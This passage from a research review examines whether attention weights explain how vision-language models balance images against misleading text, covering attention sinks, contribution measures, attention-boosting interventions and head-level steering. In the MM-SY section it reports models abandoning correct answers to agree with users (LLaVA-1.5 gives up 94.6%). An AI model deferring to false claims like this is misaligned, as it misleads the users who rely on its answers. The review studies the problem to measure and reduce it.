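A harder version of the test replaced words with their opposites, starting at the beginning of the directions and moving gradually towards the end. In two of the models, CorrectNav and DualVLN, movements late in the route stayed stable until the errors reached further into the directions. So these models seem to rely on different parts of the text as they move through the building, and an error that has no effect at one point could cause a wrong turn later. Similarly, a single question about a picture may reveal little about how much of a long document a model can use.

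The apparent reliability of the text matters too. In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar showed six vision-language models a picture of a marker on a ruled line, with a sentence that gave a slightly different position, stated as a range. They varied how blurred the marker was and how wide the range was, then calculated from each answer how much weight the model had given to the picture. All six models gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable relative to the sentence, but they adjusted less than an ideal observer would. The average weight on the picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across the models, compared with 0.15 to 0.54 for an ideal observer. None of the models neglected the short text, and some almost ignored the picture.

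Between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the midpoint of the stated range. An average weight of 0.3 on the picture can therefore come from a model that copies the text on most questions and relies on the picture for the rest. A model could similarly ignore the text completely on some questions and follow it on others. Averaged over many questions, this would look like mild but constant inattention.

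## What can attention weights not show?

The balance and inattention explanations are both claims about which information determines a model's answer. An attention weight measures only how strongly one token draws on another in one head of one layer. Attention weights can therefore make a model that relies on the image look as if it relies on the text, or the reverse.

### A large weight can carry almost nothing

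Suppose an attention head attends to only two tokens, the word "broccoli" and an image token that covers the pepper. To keep the arithmetic simple, each value vector has two entries. The first raises the score of the answer "pepper" and the second raises the score of "broccoli".

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "broccoli" (text) | 0.9 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.09) |
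| Pepper (image) | 0.1 | (5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The head's output is the sum of the last column, (0.5, 0.09), which favours "pepper". Its attention is 90% on text, but about 85% of its output comes from the image. A model with many heads like this would keep the right answer while appearing to neglect the image, and a researcher might wrongly count it as evidence against the balance explanation. Likewise, a false sentence that gets a tenth of the attention could still decide the answer, so a small share of attention doesn't show that the model ignored the sentence.

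Attention weights also can't show which answer a token supports. The model computes them before it chooses a word, so the weight of 0.9 is the same whether we ask about "pepper" or "broccoli". Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, use a measure that does depend on the word. For each token, they calculate

contribution = Σ α · (r · v), summed over all heads and layers

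where α is the attention weight, v is the value vector and r is the direction in which a change to that head's output would raise the score of the word the model produced. A contribution can be negative, which an attention weight never is.

Cascone and colleagues applied their measure to nine models that take video and sound, and in one test combined the video of one event with the sound of another. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, words for the event on screen got an average contribution of 8.32 from the video and 0.19 from the sound. Words for the event it could only hear got 0.00 from the video and 5.90 from the sound. The researchers also compared several measures with the effects of silencing the sound or blacking out the video. In the three models they used for this comparison, attention-based scores matched those effects less well than their own measure did.

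A model can succeed in one case and fail in another even when its attention weights are nearly the same. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a text-only model with instructions not to use a particular word. In cases where the model would otherwise have been very likely to use the word, its attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Its attention to "Do not" was 0.006 whether it failed or obeyed.

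### Sinks can make either side look important

Attention sinks combine large weights with small value vectors. The sink near the start of the prompt raises the text's share of attention, but images can contain sinks too. Zhang, Martin and colleagues counted an image token as a sink if it got at least 100 times the average attention for an image token and lay outside the object in question. Qwen3-VL-8B had about four of these sinks per image, and in the layer where they were strongest they took 66% of all attention on the image, compared with 2% in InternVL3-8B.

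Two models can look equally balanced only because we count the image sinks. Suppose Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B both split their attention in that layer 50–50 between the image and the question. Without the sinks, Qwen3-VL-8B's 50% on the image falls to 17%, so the question gets about three times as much attention as the rest of the image. InternVL3-8B's split stays almost even.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues then altered the image sinks' key vectors so that the sinks no longer attracted attention, but left their value vectors unchanged. In the four models that had strong image sinks and could attend to the whole prompt, the attention went back to the text sink, whose share rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy changed by at most three points. In InternVL3.5-8B, the text sink's share rose from 44% to 65%, which would look like a large shift from image to text if we counted the sink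 as text. Accuracy changed little because the image sinks had supplied only 3% to 16% of their layer's attention output, measured by its size.

Two other papers support this. In an example from *VisiPruner* (2025), image sinks received 0.053 of the attention, and removing them raised the text sinks' share by 0.051. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that image sinks are nearly identical across pictures, with a similarity above 0.95, even before the language model processes them. They can therefore hold little information about any particular picture.

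Leaving sinks out of the count is a reasonable correction, but it doesn't remove all of their influence. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) notes that changing only a sink's score does not affect the ratios among the other tokens. If a sink takes 80% of the attention, the image 12% and the text 8%, the image gets one and a half times as much as the text, and this ratio stays the same if only the sink's score changes. However, the paper also found that image and question tokens have key vectors that partly point in the same direction as the sink's. Shrinking that part changes how attention is divided between the image and the question.

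Excluding every token that looks like a sink would also be a mistake. In the Gemma 4 models, the image tokens that receive the most attention have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues tried to remove them, the models' outputs changed much more. *The Illusion of Grounding* avoids part of the problem by excluding tokens before the image, but its image share still includes any sinks within the image.

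Sinks can also make a model seem inattentive to a document when it isn't. Across several layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a sink takes an average of 57% of the attention. At that level, a document that gets 10% of the total has about 23% of the attention that doesn't go to the sink.

### Text tokens can carry information about the image

A multimodal model's later layers can use the image while attending mainly to text, because earlier layers have copied information from the image into the text tokens. Kaduri and colleagues tested this in *What's in the Image?* by asking InternVL2-76B, a large open model, to describe 80 photographs. As the model wrote each description, the words of the request received more than 60% of the attention, though they made up less than 5% of the tokens. The request was just "describe the image", so its words on their own contained nothing about the picture.

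The researchers then blocked all attention from the description to the image tokens, so the model could get information about the picture only through the request. They had a language model list the objects in the new description and compare them with those in the original. The average F1 score was 0.4, where 1 means the lists match and 0 means they have nothing in common.

In one example that scored 0.4, the original description mentioned an elderly man with glasses and a hat, standing in a kitchen. With the direct route blocked, the model still mentioned the man, the glasses and the hat, but gave him a beard and put him outdoors among trees. The text tokens seem to have carried the main subject of the picture but lost much of the detail.

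Blocking attention from the request to the image, while leaving the direct route open, reduced the score to zero. This result may overstate how much the model normally depends on the indirect route, since a model never encounters such a block in training and may break down when it does. The partial success in the first experiment is stronger evidence for the indirect route, because the model named objects it could have learned about only through text tokens.

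Blocking the model's attention to the image from layer 40 of 80 onwards also barely changed its descriptions. This is a reason for caution about *The Illusion of Grounding*, where the clearest changes in image attention came in the last third of the layers. The models in that paper are much smaller and the task is different, but late attention to the image may have little effect on their answers too.

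Image information doesn't spread evenly over the text. *From Vision to Language* (2026) blocked the connections from the image to particular words in two candidate answers, and nouns were consistently among the most affected words. So if the last token attends to "veggie" in the pizza question, a researcher would count this as attention to text, although that word may be one of the main places where the model stores image information.

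Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure how much useful information the image and question tokens hold at each layer. They used partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts:

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

V is the average of the image tokens' states, L is the average of the question tokens' states, and Y is the target, which here relates to the correct answer. R is the information that both sources contain. U_V is the information that only the image tokens contain, U_L is the information that only the question tokens contain, and S is the information available only by combining the two.

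In LLaVA-1.5-7B, U_L made up about 82% of the total at the last layer, averaged over six kinds of question, and U_V, the information found only in the image tokens, made up about 6%. U_L describes where the information is, and the question tokens may have picked it up from the image, so the figure does not mean that 82% of the answer comes from the text. Wu, Zhang and Zhou conclude that the model translates visual evidence into its representation of the language, because U_V declined through the layers while U_L rose steeply from about layer 19 of 32.

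To test this, they blocked all attention from the question to the image in LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that U_V, S and the total would all rise, because visual information would stay in the image tokens and the model would have to compensate. All three rose for two of the six kinds of question, including questions about relations between objects, where U_V rose by 18%, S by 26% and the total by 8.6%. For three other kinds, S and the total fell.

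The knockout also raises a problem for the paper's interpretation. It stopped the question tokens from taking in anything from the image, so U_L should have fallen sharply if it consisted mainly of translated visual information. Instead, it rose from 21.5 to 23.1 bits for relation questions and did not fall by more than about 3% in any case. The amounts are also hard to take literally, since 22 bits, the average total for LLaVA-1.5-7B, is enough to pick out one answer from about four million. The paper advises caution about absolute values. The experiment by Kaduri and colleagues is better evidence that image information moves into text tokens, because it measured what the model could still output.

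Attention measured at the last token can therefore miss much of the image's influence, and measuring contributions instead of weights doesn't solve this. Cascone and colleagues point out that their method credits the position the model reads from, even if the information there came from another position. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) proposes a method that also adds up the indirect paths, so it can rank image patches and words on one scale.

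### Averages can hide the heads that matter

Average attention across heads can rise even when it falls in many of them. In an example from *The Cost of Language* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to choose among four images. Replacing all the text after the images raised the average attention to them in one layer from 3.6% to 11.1%, but attention increased in only 16 of the layer's 28 heads. In another layer, the average rose from 2.8% to 4.5%, although attention increased in only half the heads. The model gave the same wrong answer before and after the replacement, despite the extra attention to the images. The paper presents this as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

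Averaging across heads can also hide a large change in one of them. Suppose only one of 28 heads affects the choice between "pepper" and "broccoli", and its attention to the image rises from 20% to 80%. If the other heads stay the same, the layer's average rises by about two percentage points. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, false documents changed the image's share of attention in the late layers by one to four points. These small changes in the average could come from a slight shift in nearly every head or a large shift in a few.

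### Differences between models may come from their design

Token counts affect the image's share of attention, and they differ between datasets as well as between models. According to *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), image tokens make up about 78% of the sequence in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and 93% in VizWiz, a set of everyday photographs with questions.

Even with better measures, researchers must choose between comparing totals and comparing amounts per token, and the choice can change which input appears to contribute more. In Cascone and colleagues' study, video contributed more than sound in total in all nine models, but sound contributed more per token in eight of them.

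Attention weights also depend on the visual encoder. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that the language model gave more attention to image tokens for which the encoder produced larger vectors. This relationship was weaker in InternVL, which the paper attributes to InternVL taking its visual features from the encoder's last layer instead of the second-to-last, as the other models do. The choice of layer could change a model's attention without making its answers more robust to misleading text.

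Comparing attention to image and text hardly makes sense in some models. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) includes Llama-3.2, which processes the image through separate cross-attention layers. Unlike LLaVA, it doesn't divide one set of attention weights between image and text tokens, so a 50–50 split between them would mean something different.

If 60% of a robust model's attention goes to the image, compared with 40% of a fragile model's, the gap might come from image resolution, attention sinks or the visual encoder. A fairer test would compare versions of one model that process images in the same way but differ in robustness because of later training.

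### Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

A model can attend to the relevant part of an image and still give the wrong answer. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with questions where people had marked the part of the image containing the answer. Many of the images were documents, receipts or signs, so the answer was often a short piece of text. For each layer, the researchers compared attention to the marked area with attention to the rest of the image, separately for right and wrong answers.

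In models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, the deeper layers gave much more attention to the area marked as containing the evidence than to the rest of the picture, even when the model answered incorrectly. Attention in these layers was a fairly good guide to where the evidence was. In the second half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's layers, a random patch from the marked area had more attention than a random patch from elsewhere about 80% of the time, compared with 59% in the first half.

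Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it. The attention results support a narrower claim, that the models attend to the right area. Attention to an area doesn't show that a model has read what is there, because the visual encoder may fail to capture small print even where attention is strongest.

The researchers also darkened the parts of each picture that got little attention in the layers best at locating evidence, then asked the question again. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points. Telling the models to look at the evidence changed accuracy by less than one point.

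LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, rising from 38.5% to 49.6%. But because of a technical problem, the experiment used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to choose which parts of the pictures to darken for the LLaVA and InternVL models, so their gains don't show that their own attention had located the evidence. The four Qwen and Gemma models gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points, which suggests that their attention contained useful information that they had not fully used. But darkening parts of a picture also removes distractions, so the gains don't prove that the models had already understood the evidence.

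None of these questions came with a separate misleading text. If the same thing happens when there is one, a model could attend closely to the pepper and still answer "broccoli", and its attention weights would not explain why. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar in MiMo-VL-7B, which focused on the relevant object equally strongly whether it rejected a false claim or repeated it.

### Is attention an explanation at all?

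Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before today's vision-language models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied networks that processed text, such as film reviews. They found that the words with the highest attention weights were often not the ones that other measures ranked as most important. They also searched for very different sets of weights that left the network's predictions almost unchanged. If a network classifies a review as positive whether its attention is on "brilliant" or on an actor's name, the weight on "brilliant" can't explain the classification.

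Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the parameters that compute them and treated each weight as if it could vary independently. A trained model might never produce the alternative weights. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the alternative attention patterns that Wiegreffe and Pinter tested worked less reliably than the ones the models had learned. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) later used this argument to defend showing attention scores for sentences in legal cases.

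The balance explanation claims that models resist misleading text because of how they divide their attention, so it needs attention to be more than one explanation among several. A very different division that gives the same answers would count against it. Removing image sinks produced such a case, moving up to 21 percentage points of attention from the image to a text sink with little effect on accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection is weaker here because Zhang, Martin and colleagues changed key vectors and let the model compute the new weights itself. But since sinks carry so little content, the result is evidence about raw attention shares and leaves open whether the division of the remaining attention matters.

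The 2019 results don't transfer directly to current models. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) notes that Jain and Wallace used a simple recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time. In a modern decoder, information passes through dozens of attention layers and can reach the answer by many more routes. A test by Serrano and Smith, also from 2019, is easier to apply to current models. They removed words in order of importance and observed how soon the network's decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that attention combined with its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each weight, predicted the decision better than attention alone.

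In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that the problem is worse when a model takes several kinds of input. In his example, a model reads a chest X-ray and a clinical report and diagnoses pneumonia. One map highlights the lungs, another highlights words in the report, and both look medically sensible. But the model may have relied on the phrase "common cold" and ignored the X-ray, and neither map would reveal this. Agarwal concludes that attention shows where a model routes information but not how much each input contributed to the decision.

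Agarwal proposes removing one input and measuring how the explanation for the other changes. This comes closer to testing the balance explanation, but removing an input can also mislead. When Cascone and colleagues muted the audio for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the audio's average contribution to words naming the source of a sound fell by 0.66, while the video's rose by 0.69. The words' scores hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at the output would have concluded that the audio had not mattered.

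### What attention weights are still good for

Attention can help to predict errors within one model, where the number of layers, the image processing and the usual sinks stay the same, as it did in *The Illusion of Grounding* (AUROC 0.69 to 0.77). *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (Fazli, Wei and Zhu, 2025) found a similar pattern when InstructBLIP described pictures. Words for objects that weren't there depended less on the image than words for real objects. The paper measured this dependence by tracing influence through all the layers, because raw weights from single layers don't reliably show how important a token is. Position may explain part of the gap, since dependence on the image fell as a description went on and the invented objects tended to come later.

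Attention can also suggest which heads to test. A natural candidate is a head that attends to the pepper when the model answers correctly and to "broccoli" when it doesn't, but such a head may have no effect on the answer. *Believing Is Seeing* selects heads more strictly, scoring each by how much its output favours the image's answer over the one the model would otherwise expect. It then disables the chosen heads and compares the effect with that of disabling random heads in the same layers.

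Finally, if a model's deeper layers attend strongly to the pepper, and the tokens there aren't sinks, then a wrong answer can't be because the model failed to attend to that part of the picture. It is harder to show that a model did not use a piece of text. Attention is the only way for information to move from one token to another in these decoders, so a sentence cannot affect the answer if no later token attends to it in any head or layer. Low average attention is much weaker evidence, because one head in an early layer may be enough to pass on the sentence's information.

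## Does shifting attention towards the image make models resist wrong text?

Besides recording attention, researchers have directly increased models' attention to the image and checked whether the answers change. If the balance explanation is right that text-following models give too much attention to the text, this increase should help them keep correct answers when the text is false and still accept true text.

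### How researchers shift attention

Most methods boost the scores of the image tokens before softmax, not the finished weights. The approach goes back to Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, who wanted to stop models from describing objects that weren't there. They had noticed that models sometimes repeated the same invented object after the picture was gone, with only their own earlier words to go on. Their rule for each image token *j* is

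s′ⱼ = sⱼ + α · |sⱼ|

where sⱼ is the score between the last token and image token *j*, and α sets the strength of the boost (0.5 for LLaVA). The full method also subtracts part of the prediction that the model makes without the image, so its results don't come from attention alone.

Because the boost depends on the size of the score, it also changes how attention is spread within the image. Suppose two image tokens have scores of 4 and 1, so the first gets about 20 times as much weight as the second. With α at 0.5, the scores become 6 and 1.5, and the ratio rises to about 90. If the scores are −1 and −4, they become −0.5 and −2, and the ratio falls from about 20 to 4.5. An improvement could therefore come from the changed distribution of attention within the image rather than from more attention to the image overall.

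Adding the same constant to every image score avoids this problem, since it leaves the ratios among image tokens unchanged. Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, derive the constant that gives the image a chosen share M of the attention:

c = log[M / (1 − M)] + log T − log V

T is the sum of exp(score) over the text tokens, and V is the same sum over the image tokens. For an even split, M is 0.5 and the first term is zero.

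Most experiments push attention towards the image without aiming for a particular split, so they can't show that an even split works better than a lopsided one. An exception is *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on counting objects in artificial pictures. One of its five settings, "balance", is meant to give the image 40% of the attention. It multiplies the image weights by the target share divided by the current share, then rescales all the weights.

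As written, this rule doesn't give the image the intended share of attention. If the image starts with 10% and the target is 40%, the rule multiplies the image's weights by four, so they add up to 0.4, while the other weights still add up to 0.9. After rescaling, the image has 31%. Reaching 40% would take a factor of six. Sengupta and colleagues report modest gains in counting from targeted changes to attention, but their task involves no misleading text.

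### Fewer wrong claims accepted, and fewer right ones

In *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested whether more attention to the image makes models less deferential to users. Their benchmark, MM-SY, has 1,500 questions about pictures, each with four possible answers. After the model answers, the user asks it to switch to a wrong option if it was right, or to the right option if it was wrong. LLaVA-1.5 almost always agreed with the user, giving up 94.6% of its correct answers and accepting 98.6% of the corrections.

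The researchers then trained LLaVA-1.5 to reject wrong suggestions and accept right ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples, it abandoned fewer of its correct answers (25.4%) but accepted only 42.1% of corrections. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, these figures fell to 5.4% and 1.7%. Both trained versions gave image tokens more attention relative to text tokens from about layer 15 onwards. The increase was larger after DPO, so the version that attended most to the image also rejected nearly every correction.

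This led Li and colleagues to boost image attention directly in three untrained models, using the same kind of rule as Liu and colleagues.

| Model | Layers boosted | Correct at first (%) | Correct answers given up (%) | Corrections accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 84.7 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16–32 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 67.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1–16 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 1.4 |
| BLIP-2 | None | 71.9 | 38.3 | 25.6 |
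| BLIP-2 | 16–32 | 71.5 | 34.3 | 24.5 |
| InstructBLIP | None | 78.0 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 16–32 | 69.7 | 59.6 | 62.0 |

Boosting attention to the image in the higher layers made all three models give up fewer correct answers. Li and colleagues conclude that too little attention to the image in these layers is a key reason models defer to wrong text.

The last column, however, suggests that the boost made LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP less responsive to the user in general. It reduced acceptance of both wrong and right suggestions by 32% in LLaVA-1.5 and by 13% in InstructBLIP, with no sign that either model got better at telling them apart. This looks more like inattention to text than a balance between image and text. BLIP-2 was slightly more selective, but its changes were small.

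Boosting image attention in the lower layers made LLaVA-1.5 look more robust while damaging it. The model switched away from far fewer correct answers, but its initial accuracy dropped to 26.8%, about what guessing among four options would achieve.

All three models date from 2023, and later results for boosting are mixed. In *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, Lee and Hwang (2026) applied Liu and colleagues' method to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of the model's picture descriptions that included an invented object fell from 52.9% to 35.5%. But on MMHal, a second hallucination benchmark, the share of faulty answers rose slightly, from 71.3% to 72.3%.

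### More attention to the question can help more than attention to the image

Chan and colleagues shared the system prompt's attention between image and text. They also tried moving it to only one of the two, and moving attention directly between image and text. Each transfer moved all of the source's attention in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers. The table shows the results on HallusionBench, where "yes" is the right answer to 42% of the questions.

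| Attention moved | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 89.8 |
| From system prompt to text | 58.0 | 39.1 |
| From system prompt to image | 51.5 | 65.8 |
| From text to image | 47.2 | 83.4 |
| From image to text | 45.5 | 89.7 |

Moving the system prompt's attention to the text helped more than moving it to the image. The same was true on three similar benchmarks, and the two tied on a fourth. This counts against the idea that the model's only problem was too little attention to the image. The boosting method of Liu and colleagues, which is based on that idea, left accuracy on HallusionBench at 45.6%.

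The last two rows matter more for the balance explanation because they show the largest possible shifts between image and text in these layers. Even so, accuracy changed by less than two points in either direction. The text tokens may already hold what the model needs from the picture by this stage, as the knockouts by Kaduri and colleagues suggest. The balance could still matter in earlier layers. But when Chan and colleagues made such wholesale transfers in the first half of the model, accuracy fell whatever the source and destination, so the method can't separate the effect of balance from general damage there.

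Much of the improvement on HallusionBench came from answering "no" more often. A model that answered "yes" at random 90% of the time would score about 44%, and one that did so 39% of the time would score about 52%. This difference accounts for roughly eight of the 12 points that the model gained when the text received the system prompt's attention. The model also seems to have got somewhat better at telling questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no", which would account for the other four.

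Other results also suggest a fairly narrow effect. On the yes/no questions in the NaturalBench benchmark, sharing the system prompt's attention between image and text raised accuracy from 60.2% to 66.0%. On questions with options A and B, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The researchers also showed LLaVA a pizza topped with strawberries and asked whether the scene was normal. The transfer changed its answer from "yes" to "no", although its explanation described the topping as untypical both times.

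On MME, a benchmark on which LLaVA already answered "yes" a little too rarely, the transfers lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 66.4% when the image received the system prompt's attention and to 61.3% when the text did. Chan and colleagues offer a different explanation, suggesting that attention to the system prompt encourages the model to rely on a coarse summary of its input, which is good enough for recognising a landmark or a type of scene but not for spotting small differences.

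A bias towards "yes" is also a different fault from following misleading text. In these tests the text was just the question, so more attention to it could help the model understand it. If a false caption came with the question, the same transfer of attention would also strengthen the caption's influence.

### Restoring image attention after adding documents

Jung and Wang studied a case with much more text, in which a search tool adds documents to a question about an image. MedGemma-4B, a Google model for medical images, had to report on chest X-rays using five retrieved reports. The middle one was the correct report for that X-ray, and the other four belonged to other X-rays. With these reports, the model succeeded in 28.0% of the cases it had failed from the image alone, but failed in 13.6% of the cases where it had succeeded.

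The documents reduced the share of attention that the last input token gave to the image and spread that attention more thinly across it. Jung and Wang attribute the lost answers to these changes. But in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found no statistical difference in either measure between the answers that the documents made wrong and those that were correct. The drop in image attention therefore can't explain which answers were lost. It might still weaken the image's influence on every answer and change only the borderline ones.

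For their remedy, they first run the model without the documents to measure the image's share of attention and how concentrated that attention is. They then run it with the documents and adjust the image scores to bring both measures back towards their original values, or to push the share past its original value if they choose a stronger setting. They also lower the scores of text near the start and end of the prompt when those scores are unusually high. The arrows in the table show the effect of these changes when the documents are present.

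| Model and images | Correct answers lost (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, chest X-rays | 13.6 → 8.4 | 28.0 → 24.3 | 66.3 → 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, people in various occupations | 5.4 → 4.6 | 26.6 → 50.3 | 84.3 → 88.6 |
| SkySenseGPT-7B, aerial scenes | 24.8 → 23.6 | 44.7 → 44.0 | 65.7 → 66.3 |

MedGemma again made less use of helpful text, but the trade-off was better than in MM-SY. It lost 38% fewer correct answers and made only 13% fewer corrections. SkySenseGPT improved so little that its accuracy stayed below the 68.9% it reached without documents.

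The large rise in corrections for Qwen2.5-VL is weak evidence of how it uses text, because only the picture contained the answer. The model had to choose pronouns that matched the person in the photograph, and the added document was a gender-neutral article about that person's occupation.

The remedy simultaneously changes the image's share of attention, how concentrated the image attention is and how the text is weighted, so the gains don't show that the image's share was responsible. The documents also weren't written to contradict the images, although reports on other patients' X-rays can easily do so.

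The study does complicate the inattention explanation. MedGemma's reports overlapped most with the last part of the retrieved text, and the model was more accurate when the key evidence appeared there. A false claim in the middle of a long document might therefore do less harm than the same claim at the end. If so, a test that always puts the claim in the middle could make a model look more robust than it is.

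### Training that changes attention and answers together

Lee and Hwang trained models to rely more on images by choosing which parts of the training data to learn from. For each word of an answer, they measured how much the image helped the model to predict it:

visual information gain = loss without the image − loss with the image

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word. The no-image case uses a heavily blurred picture. Words such as "black" and "standing" had high gains in the training data, while "of" and "the" had gains near zero. The researchers kept the 70% of image examples with the highest average gain, and trained only on the words in them whose gain was above the same threshold.

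They then repeated the test by Deng and colleagues in which a false description accompanies a photograph. The new training raised accuracy from 32.1% to 42.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 36.8% to 42.9% for the 13-billion-parameter version, and from 30.5% to 39.3% for a related model, ShareGPT4V-7B. Without the false description, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored about 78% with or without the new training. In all three models, the new training also raised the image's share of attention in every layer.

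Training changes most of a model's parameters at once, so something other than the extra attention may have made the models more robust. For example, training may have made the states of the image tokens more informative, or made later layers better at using them. Heads could then have learned to attend to the image more because its tokens had become more useful, and the extra attention would be a by-product. Lee and Hwang also measured attention on ordinary photographs, without the false descriptions, so the shift may not occur in the cases where the model resists the false text.

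Giving the newly trained model the attention weights of the old one would test whether its robustness depends on the change in attention. If it then followed false descriptions as often as it did before the new training, the change would be necessary for its robustness. It would also help to test both versions with true descriptions, because the models' steady scores on text-only benchmarks don't show whether they still use a true description when they also have an image.

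In *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) combined training with a direct intervention. They tested whether models detect contradictions between two sources. Some models pointed out about 90% of contradictions between sources of the same kind, such as two texts, but as few as 3% when one source was an image and the other a text. Models detected contradictions between two images about as well as between two texts, so poor vision alone doesn't explain the gap.

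To compare how much the image and text contributed, Wu and colleagues multiplied attention weights by value vectors and measured the size of the result. In LLaVA-NeXT, text contributed more than the image. When they added a constant to the image tokens' attention scores, detection of contradictions improved by 18%. This is better causal evidence than a training study can give, since the model's parameters stayed the same. But they don't claim that equal contributions are best, and the same kind of boost added only one or two points on two benchmarks of difficult visual questions.

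One proposed explanation for the imbalance is that softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a model scores image tokens three points lower than text tokens. In a prompt with only text or only images, the gap has no effect, so training on such prompts wouldn't close it. In a mixed prompt, the gap gives each text token about 20 times the weight of an image token. This explanation is incomplete because ordinary visual training examples already pair an image with a written question, so the gap would affect them too.

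To close the gap, Wu and colleagues combined a text task and an unrelated image task in one prompt and trained Qwen2.5-VL to answer both. Compared with training on the same tasks separately, this reduced the imbalance by 34% and doubled the model's detection of contradictions. Again, attention may not explain the improved detection. The combined prompts also taught the model to handle two sources in turn and report on each, which is useful practice for pointing out that they disagree.

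A model can also detect a contradiction without keeping the right answer. For example, it might reply that the picture shows pepper but the text mentions broccoli, and leave the conflict unresolved.

### The right attention on the wrong content

An experiment on text-only models suggests that a good attention pattern may not help, and may even do harm, without the content it belongs to. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added typos to 10% of the words in school mathematics problems. The typos split words into unusual tokens, which received a disproportionate share of the models' attention.

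The researchers ran each problem with and without the errors. They then copied the attention scores from the clean run into the corrupted one, restored the clean words' embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens when they enter the model), or did both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered. A negative number means accuracy fell further.

| Model | Accuracy lost to errors (points) | Clean attention only (%) | Clean content only (%) | Both (%) |
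|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41 | +56 | +71 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25 | +25 | +54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59 | −27 | +45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164 | +21 | −50 |

Combining clean attention with corrupted words caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy in every model except Mistral. In Llama, accuracy fell another 14 points. Restoring both attention and content significantly recovered accuracy in every model except Qwen, whose percentages are unreliable because it had lost little accuracy to begin with. Each cell is based on 100 problems, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain for all four models.

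The amount of misdirected attention also predicted the damage poorly. In a related test, errors in the relevant part of a problem lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while errors in an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowered it by 2.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The errors drew attention in both cases, but accuracy depended far more on whether they had destroyed information the model needed, such as a number that appeared only once.

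If the same holds for images, boosting attention to image tokens can help only when those tokens carry the answer in a form the model can use. A model whose visual encoder can't tell pepper from broccoli won't improve by attending more closely to the image. But the result may not carry over, because typing errors damage the tokens themselves, whereas a false caption is still readable.

The same design would work for the pizza question, with the true and false sentences replacing the clean and corrupted problems. If using the attention scores from the true run restored the answer "pepper" while the word "broccoli" remained in the text, the division of attention would explain the change in answer. If only a change of content restored it, that would be evidence against the balance explanation for that model.

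## Which heads and pathways decide between image and text?

The choice between image and text may depend on only a few attention heads, which a model's overall balance of attention would not reveal. To find such heads, researchers change one head at a time and check whether the answer changes. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced MC², a dataset that two of the studies in this section use. Each of its 2,000 items contains a question, a photograph, and a passage that fits the scene but supports a different answer than the photograph does. In one item, the photograph shows a man running, while the passage describes him standing still with a clipboard at the edge of a soccer field.

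### Heads that promote one source and heads that follow the question

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* tested four models on pictures with contradictory captions, such as a car captioned "an image of a horse". Some questions asked what was in the image and others asked what the caption said. In Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers then multiplied each head's output at the last prompt token by numbers from −10 to 10, one head at a time.

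They describe two kinds of head. A promotion head makes answers from one source more likely, whichever source the question asks about. For example, amplifying a caption promotion head makes "horse" more likely even when the question is about the image. A router head makes answers more likely when they come from the source the question asks about. The researchers found these heads using Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, then tested them on other datasets. The table shows accuracy (%) with one head's output multiplied by 10.

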